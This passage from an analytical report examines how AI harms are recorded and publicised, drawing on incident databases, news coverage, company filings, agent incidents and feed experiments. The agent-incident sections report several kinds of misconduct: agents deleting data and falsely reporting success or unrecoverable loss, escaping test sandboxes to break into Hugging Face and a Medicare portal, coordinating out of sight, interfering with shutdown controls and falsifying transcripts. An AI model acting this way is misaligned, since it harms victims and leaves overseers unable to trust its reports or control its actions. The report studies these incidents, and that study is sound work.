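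The OECD monitor does not depend on volunteers, but it still has the problem of the four-day window. If coverage of one chatbot scandal comes in five bursts over two months, the monitor may list five incidents with a few articles each. This raises the incident count and lowers the number of articles per incident, while the amount of attention stays the same. To measure attention, researchers have to count news stories separately from any database, and preferably count the readers too.

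### What newspapers covered

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 12,385 articles that described a negative effect of AI. They then used a language model to sort the effects into the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of published lists of AI risks.

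Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as job losses and inequality, appeared in about 36% of the articles, and malicious use in about 33%. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in about 20%, and safety failures and misinformation in around 19% each. Human-computer interaction, the category closest to a lonely person's long conversations with a chatbot, received the least coverage, at 9.3%. It includes overreliance on AI, emotional dependence on it and the loss of human control over decisions.

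Conversational harms and less visible failures are each spread over several of these categories, so the results are weaker evidence than they first appear against the view that the press covers little besides chatbots. An abusive chatbot reply counts as toxic content, for example, and an invented fact as misinformation. Right-leaning American outlets gave discrimination and toxic content more space than left-leaning ones, 36.1% of their articles against 24.9%, and their stories included Google's Gemini producing images of the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. Both stories fall into the same category, though the images are easier to show in print than a biased loan decision.

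The search terms could also have excluded some of the less visible failures. Allaham and colleagues looked for articles containing any of 40 terms, which included "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" but not "algorithm" or "recommender system". A story about a formula that cut people's care hours, or a feed that promoted angry posts, would appear only if it also used a word such as "AI". The sample also ends in October 2024, before most of the news reports about suicides and chatbots. Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles their filters selected.

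Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with research. According to the MIT repository, 71% of research papers mentioned malicious use, making it the third most common category, and it ranked second in the news. Misinformation ranked last in the papers, at 46%, but around the middle in the news. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists favour harms with tangible effects on society, while researchers pay more attention to the technical failings of AI systems.

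That conclusion needs caution. The papers in the repository are lists of risks, so each will naturally mention many, while a news article may mention one or two. The higher figure for misinformation in the papers, 46% against 19% in the news, therefore doesn't mean that researchers cover it more than twice as heavily as journalists do. Only the rankings can be compared, and the gap in ranking for malicious use is a single place. The claim about influence on research concerns which risks researchers spend their time and grants on, and the comparison can't show that because a mention in a list is not a research project.

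### The conversations that nobody reports

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on one of the most serious conversational harms. They asked how many times a year a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a user in the United States sought support for such thoughts.

Researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 2025 matches were six individual cases, three safety tests and three articles about the general problem. The OECD monitor gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

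The researchers then estimated the true numbers. They calculated how many Americans used chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the proportion of its users in the United States, which gave about 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the researchers applied that percentage to every week. Based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, they assumed that the chatbot's response fell short in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

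| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The total rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by nearly half. The published calculation of the fall, "3/1.7 = 0.55", has the division backwards. It should be 1.7/3, which is about 0.57, so the conclusion that the rate fell still holds.

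These figures also make it possible to break down the sixfold rise in recorded incidents. The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure tripled, and the harm per exposure fell to about 56% of its earlier level. For recorded incidents to rise sixfold, the share of harms recorded must have grown about 3.6 times, or about 1.8 times if we count only the six individual cases in 2025. These multiples are imprecise because there were so few incidents. On these estimates, each conversation was becoming safer and reporters and contributors were recording a larger share of cases, though someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

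The estimate leans on several strong assumptions:

- Users of every chatbot behave like users of ChatGPT, and every chatbot responds as ChatGPT does. Google had published no equivalent figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI and similar apps are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users, so their record could be worse.
- The 0.15% figure from October 2025 held for the whole of both years. The threefold rise in exposure therefore comes entirely from growth in the number of users.
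- Each user at risk has about one such conversation a week.
- OpenAI's failure rates apply to all these conversations. The company measured them on conversations that it described as "challenging", so they probably overstate the failures in ordinary ones.

Mengesha and colleagues describe their confidence as medium. After allowing for rough margins of error, they put the chance that the rate fell while exposure rose at 58.6%, and the chance that both rose at 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% was inconclusive.

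Yearly totals also hide changes during 2025. The same inputs, with a ChatGPT share of about three-quarters at the start of the year, give an estimate of roughly 65,000 harmful responses a week in January and about 29,000 in December, although the number of users more than tripled. If OpenAI's reported improvements were real and other companies matched them, the yearly total rose even though weekly harmful responses were falling by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

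Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there were hundreds of thousands of harmful conversations for every handful in the database. A transcript is easy to quote, but someone has to make the private chat public first. Kevin Roose, as a columnist, had a professional reason to publish his, whereas a person in crisis has little reason to publish a conversation about suicide and may not realise that the chatbot responded badly. Often the transcript becomes public only because relatives find it after a death. The deaths that helped to prompt legislation are therefore a small and unusual part of the problem.

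People who contrast visible chatbot failures with hidden failures in other AI systems are comparing only the publicised part of chatbot harm with all the harm from those other systems. The number of recorded chatbot scandals doesn't measure how much harm chatbots do in conversation, and even heavy coverage of a few cases could be too little. This doesn't mean that conversational harm is the larger problem, since a feeble reply to someone in distress may do no damage, or it may be one step towards a death.

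The estimate was possible only because OpenAI published figures of the kind Sayash Kapoor had complained were missing, and it published them for only one harm on one product. No lender has published similar figures for the postcode model, so Mengesha and colleagues' method would have to stop at the first step. They recommend calling the trend unclassifiable in such cases, which is better than treating an empty database as evidence that nothing went wrong.

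### What companies told investors

Public records of AI risk include company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as well as news stories. In these filings, companies must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents with the filings to see whether companies had warned of the kind of harm that later happened, or mentioned it afterwards.

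Language models sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in company filings into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder checked samples and largely agreed with the models' labels. Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with filings from before and after the event. For half of those (950), none of these filings mentioned the incident's type of risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

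Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how incidents are matched with the risks disclosed in company filings. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent news sites in Turkey by 60–80%, which threatened their income and with it press freedom. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after the incident.

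The pair looks like an example of a quotable harm crowding out a less visible one, and the overall numbers seem to fit that pattern. Filings mentioned the relevant risk in 67% of system failures, such as false outputs, security flaws and unreliable performance, but in 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and concentration of power. Companies anticipated 1% of the social system harms, compared with the 29% they would have anticipated if they had named risks at random with the same total number of warnings.

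Allmendinger and colleagues offer a financial explanation instead. A failed product can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, and people can complain or sue when a company violates their privacy. When a search engine weakens a country's press, hardly anyone has a claim against the company, so the harm may never become a financial risk. The rest of the data fits this explanation better than one based on visibility. Fraud and deepfake scams get plenty of news coverage, but 42% of those incidents had no matching disclosure, perhaps because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Filings by Alphabet, Meta and Snap also largely omitted the risks of people relying unsafely on their chatbots, although stories about such cases are among the most quotable. But publicity can itself lead to lawsuits, and the researchers observed disclosures rather than costs, so they can't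 rule out that visibility plays some part.

Changes over time offer a small test of diversion. If excitement about chatbots had drawn companies' attention away from other dangers, warnings about those dangers should have become rarer after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Mostly they became more common. For a group of risks that includes discrimination, privacy and employment as well as toxic content and unsafe use, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. New European rules came into force in the same period, so ChatGPT may not be the cause, but companies were evidently able to attend to more than one risk. The exception was social system harms, for which the share was 99% before 2024 and 96% since, so there was almost no earlier concern for chatbots to displace.

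A match also means only that a company named a type of risk somewhere in its filings, often in a general sentence about AI, and the warning may have changed nothing inside the company. OpenAI isn't among the companies because it doesn't file with the SEC, though it is linked to more incidents than any company that does except Alphabet. The comparison covers only the 1,901 incidents that had already entered a database, usually through news reports, so if the lender with the postcode model left discrimination out of its filings for years, that would never count as an omission.

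## Agent errors found in logs and later disclosures

An AI agent's mistake may show up only in a log, the record a computer keeps of each command it runs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed agent incidents from earlier in the year, including one that the affected organisation had missed. The disclosures give some idea of how long an agent's error can stay hidden. Some of the incidents became major news, which counts against the claim that public attention goes to quotable chatbot failures.

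### Why an agent's error can go unseen

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur and investor, was using it to build a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that Lemkin wrote his main restrictions in capital letters, and that the agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth day it deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also generated 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent incorrectly answered that he could not.

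Huang writes that the fake records were meant to hide the damage. That may be right, but an agent that fills gaps with invented data would produce the same result without trying to hide anything. In either case, a database with thousands of plausible entries looks healthy at a glance. The false answer about recovery was arguably the more dangerous error, because Lemkin would have lost the data for good if he had believed it.

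Huang argues that such failures occur because people authorise an agent's work at one level and suffer the consequences at another. Lemkin approved the task of building a database. The agent then carried out a long series of operations. Each was plausible and none triggered a hard stop, but the outcome was harmful. Huang notes that an approval record might contain 47 green lights without showing where they lead.

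Checking individual steps works badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent needs 200 commands to finish a job, and each command independently has a 99.5% chance of being acceptable to the owner. The chance that all 200 are acceptable is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so most jobs would contain at least one bad command. If a job contains exactly one, a supervisor who reads ten commands at random has a 5% chance of seeing it, and might not recognise it as a mistake.

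Comparing the finished database with the original would work much better in a case like Lemkin's, since 1,206 missing records are hard to overlook. It would work less well if the agent had changed the phone numbers in a dozen records and left the total the same.

Two other cases in Huang's essay were also easier to notice than most. Amazon's coding tool chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest emails she might delete and to wait for her approval, but the agent's memory system lost that instruction and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut the program down by hand. She was watching while it happened, but someone who had left the agent running overnight might not have noticed the missing emails for weeks, or ever.

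### When the agent reports success

An agent's owner usually reads the agent's own report first, and sometimes reads nothing else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found several cases in which the report was wrong. They gave six agents their own virtual computers, email accounts and access to a chat server. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

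In one test, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and approved a drastic option, it reset its own email software and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had also cut off Ash's access to email, which the owner had to set up again. The next day the owner asked Ash for a post about the previous day, and Ash included the line "Nuclear options work". Anyone who relied on that post would have thought the deletion had succeeded.

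In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file for changes. Ash started two background programs that had no instruction to stop, and replied "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running. Two other agents stored growing records of their conversations with someone who wasn't their owner. That person then sent about ten large attachments, and the email server stopped working. The agents hadn't warned their owner about the storage they were using.

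People misread agents too. Early in the study, an owner saw two agents replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that weaknesses exist, and they reasoned that a single concrete example is enough to prove one. They weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail. They deliberately provoked the agents, the software was at an early stage, and the study also describes five attempts that the agents resisted. So we can't infer how often an ordinary business agent reports a failed job as finished. But the study is a good reason not to use customer complaints to count agent errors, because a customer who has just read that the job is done has no reason to complain.

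### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The best-documented case began during an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but the agents began leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to agents stuck on 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly.

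Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company then used AI tools to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July, when nobody at the company knew which model was behind it. OpenAI began investigating after a separate alert about its own systems on 19 July. It connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

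OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and later that month an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers handling it didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these and other signs as warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on. The evidence was in the logs and some employees had seen part of it, but nobody had considered it all together.

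The second case took much longer to surface. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the message the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the impact "low".

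Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

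Outsiders uncovered a third case, in which OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune*.

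Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that badly configured tests, the earliest in April, had let Anthropic's models break into three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July.

The table counts the delay from the first day of each event.

| Incident | Event | First noticed | Made public | Delay before publication |
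|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents leave messages for each other during training | 12 May | Late May, by an OpenAI team | August, by OpenAI | About three months |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 24 September, by the prime minister | 97 days |
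| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Within days by Hugging Face; 19–20 July by OpenAI | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days; 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication, by OpenAI staff | 4 September, by outside researchers | At least several weeks |

The Medicare breach happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Some reports date it to 18 June, which is also correct, because it was late morning on that day in San Francisco.

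The Hugging Face break-in became public fastest, and it is the only case in which the victim is known to have detected the intrusion itself. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to email the agency, and the announcement came 14 days after that. The first delay was a failure of detection, but the other two came from decisions people made. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone.

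Slow notification is common even when no AI is involved. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* described an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them (71%), the agency took 50 days or more to notify the regulator after learning of the breach. OpenAI's 29 days look less exceptional by comparison, although the audit covers a legal duty to tell a regulator rather than a company's duty to tell its victim.

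The table probably understates how long agent errors stay hidden, because it can include only incidents that have been found and published. An error logged in April and still unnoticed in October would already have been hidden longer than any case in the table.

### What drew the coverage

The break-in at Hugging Face eventually produced a lot of quotable text. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. When one agent found the message board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to print only thirty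 such excerpts word for word, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also quoted its agents at length and called one of its own findings "particularly vivid".

The agents' quoted messages were published too late to explain the first wave of coverage. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, before anyone had publicly named OpenAI. The main evidence available then was Hugging Face's own summary of its logs. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported OpenAI's admission. The full reports with the agents' messages came out on 26 August, more than five weeks later.

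The early articles emphasised novelty. Axios contrasted the break-in with earlier attacks in which people had used AI for single jobs, such as writing phishing emails, whereas this time an agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face said the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. One of the investigators nevertheless called the incident a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI also called it a "warning shot". This matches Slovic's argument about small accidents that signal worse to come, which may explain much of the interest in an attack that did fairly modest harm.

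The quotes seem to have affected what people discussed later. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation*, one reader asked for the name of an agent that had declined to join the attack, so that people could honour it. Another objected to the terms OpenAI had set for the investigators. A few comments on one forum are weak evidence, but the first fits the idea that readers pay more attention to a single quoted agent than to a total of 70,000 messages.

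The wiki case is a good test of quotability because the agents' posts were on a public website and, for a time, were as quotable as any chatbot transcript. They drew no wide attention until researchers reconstructed them and Reuters took up the story. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney had a similar history. The wiki had hardly any active users who could have been harmed, and much of the coverage in September was about OpenAI's silence. Two days after her first article, Nolan reported researchers' claims of further cases under the headline *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

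The Medicare breach attracted heavy coverage even though there was almost nothing to quote from the agent. Officials rated its impact as low and found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's personal records. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), published by The Straits Times, nevertheless reported that the breach "dominated headlines in Australia" and described Medicare as a prized and trusted institution. Quotable output and the size of the damage therefore don't convincingly explain the coverage. More plausible reasons are that it was reportedly the first hack of its kind in the country, that most Australians use the government service that was breached, and that a foreign company had known for weeks before telling anyone. A prominent victim seems to matter, even when it isn't a corporation.

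There are too few cases to tell whether the attention came from novelty, the identity of the victim, or anger at a cover-up, since the same incidents tend to involve all three. The cases do count against a simple version of the claim, that AI failures get attention because someone can quote the output. The Hugging Face and Medicare stories were big news based on logs and official statements.

Ordinary business errors appear to get much less attention. When OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms, ITWeb gave them one sentence in a long article on safeguards for AI agents. The Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and questions in parliament, even though the agent apparently saw no personal information. One trade article doesn't show how much coverage such errors get overall. The Replit, Amazon and Meta cases did reach a wider audience,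 but they affected an investor, one of the world's largest companies and an AI researcher. A small firm whose agent sends 40 invoices to the wrong customers is much less likely to make the news, and has good reason to keep quiet.

The incidents also offer some evidence on diversion, most of it against the idea. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review old incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry it had found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI also began monitoring training runs in real time, and when an agent breached a New South Wales government system in the autumn, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. At least among break-ins, one highly publicised failure therefore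 helped expose several hidden ones.

OpenAI adjusted its monitoring software specifically to catch the types of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. Software tuned to find agents attacking other computers will probably not flag one that refunds the wrong customer, since that agent is using a system it has permission to use. The attention that helped to uncover break-ins may therefore not have helped find ordinary mistakes. None of these disclosures contains figures that show whether that attention drew money or staff away from finding such mistakes.

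### How much the incident lists leave out

Even a specialist list of agent incidents is far from complete. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb, including deleted files, unauthorised financial transactions and agents that interfered with their own shutdown controls. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, Information Age reported in October. The database might group many affected organisations under one incident, so the true gap could be smaller than the difference between these figures.

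In early August, OpenAI disclosed further incidents during tests run by outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one, the testing company Irregular invented a target whose name happened to match that of a real website. A configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet, and the model attacked the real site. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a daily blog, wrote that he had needed to create a new tag for accidental cyberattacks to keep track of them.

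According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI admitted that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for AI behaviour that people didn't intend. Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which would help with break-ins but might not cover ordinary errors such as an incorrect invoice.

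OpenAI's figures allow a very rough estimate of how often serious incidents turn up. Its review covered "billions" of agent test and training runs. If that means two billion, 100 affected organisations come to about one for every 20 million runs. The rate per run could be much higher, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face alone, and the estimate could rise as the review continues. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and had about 50 petabytes of data to go through. The runs were also OpenAI's own experiments, some with reduced safeguards, so the estimate doesn't show how often an agent fails while working for a paying customer.

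Logs can be misleading even when a company searches them carefully. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Some activity was also missing from the data. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of agent misbehaviour, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Very few businesses would spend that long investigating a routine error such as a corrupted spreadsheet.

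Many businesses couldn't investigate an agent's errors even if they wanted to. Huang cites a finding that nearly 80% of organisations using autonomous AI can't trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible for it. Only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a particular person. These figures measure record-keeping, and an organisation with poor records could still have an agent that works well. But if the agent works badly, the organisation has no reliable way to find out, let alone report it to a database.

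A random audit would measure unreported errors more directly. A company could pick 1,000 jobs that its agent had marked as finished and compare the final state of each with what the customer had asked for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 were wrong and customers had complained about three of them. The agent's error rate would be about 3%, and 90% of its errors would have gone unreported. The sample would include unreported errors in proportion to how often they happen, whether or not they were newsworthy.

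## Field experiments on recommender systems

To learn how a social media feed affects its users, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who saw a different feed. Inspecting the feed isn't enough, because it may change its users without containing any errors. An auditor can check an AI agent's work more directly, by comparing the finished job with what the customer asked for.

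### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms use engagement ranking. The software predicts how likely a user is to react to each available post, turns the predictions into a score and puts the highest scores first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A simplified score with only two kinds would be:

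score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A post mocking the other political party has a 6% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, since some people will want to argue with it. It scores 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31 and appears first because the company gave replies five times the weight of likes, though nobody there decided to promote mockery.

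*What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) describes how Facebook gave comments and shares less weight in ranking after internal studies found that weaker engagement incentives led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation. Ravi Iyer worked at Facebook for more than four years.

### Why no anecdote can reveal the effect

A man might use such a feed for two years and end up disliking the other party more than before. Most of the posts he saw would look unremarkable in a screenshot. The news, his friends or an election might also have changed his attitude. The feed's effect is the difference between his attitude now and the attitude he would have had with a different feed, which he never saw.

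Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning many people to different feeds and comparing the averages. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people they need:

people per group = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

The number of people a study needs in each group is about 16 times the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the effect. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers differ. The 16 gives the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Researchers often ask people to rate their warmth towards a political party from 0 to 100. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and a feed shifts them by 2 points, the study needs 16 × 20² ÷ 2² = 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a 1-point shift would take 6,400.

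If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the friendlier feed would give a warmer rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 53% of the time. So we couldn't detect a 2-point effect from one person's story, however well documented. Researchers need fewer participants if they survey everyone before and after, because much of the variation comes from stable differences between people.

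### Switching the algorithm off

Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, published by CSMaP, a New York University research centre, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings.

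In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the other party (affective polarization) did not change significantly.

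Two other experiments also changed what users saw without measurably changing their attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023), and another team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Because several different interventions produced similar results, and the academics had the final say over what they published, this is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to their politics.

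Later critics questioned whether the ordinary feed was a fair comparison for the newest-first feed. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking in early November 2020 to push down untrustworthy news, and the critics estimated that these cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported. For part of the experiment, the ordinary feed therefore showed less untrustworthy news than usual, so comparisons with it may understate what the algorithm normally does. The criticism applies most directly to misinformation and doesn't show that the usual ranking would have changed anyone's attitudes.

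### What engagement ranking promoted on Twitter

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), partisanship (0.24 SD) and hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Readers didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, which counts against the defence that a feed gives people what they want. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets that users said they valued, it contained less anger but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's views.

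An audit like this measures what the ranking selects and how people feel just after reading it. A reader may be annoyed by a tweet and forget it within hours, so these figures are compatible with the null results on Facebook.

### Newer experiments on X and other platforms

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for those null results. In 2023 X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. Among the 3,759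 who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect.

The likely mechanism is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activist accounts, which they followed and kept following. If so, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect the effect, because most of their participants had already been using a ranked feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they may have differed in ways nobody measured. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.12 SD requires about 1,100 people per group, and this comparison had about 600. The estimate is therefore imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

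In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of users' X feeds instead of switching it on or off. Their browser extension intercepted each feed, and a language model labelled posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and another added more of them. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts were about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more were about 2.5 points colder.

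The plausible range for the effect of seeing fewer such posts was 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. But the two experiments moved attitudes in opposite directions, which makes a chance result less likely. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect. People who didn't notice that their feeds had changed their feelings would have had nothing to complain about or quote.

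The largest and least dramatic of these studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One added posts from reputable news outlets, for example, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults. The five together narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by 1.5 points. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years' increase.

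| Experiment | People | Length | Significant effects | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Views moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions when switched on | Affective polarization, party identity, well-being; political views when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved down or up | 1,256 | 10 days, 7 with a changed feed | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder towards the other party | Rates of reposting and liking; emotions after the study |
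| Stray and colleagues, five new rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarization index down 0.027 SD; slightly worse experiences on the platforms | Well-being, news knowledge, empathy, support for partisan violence |

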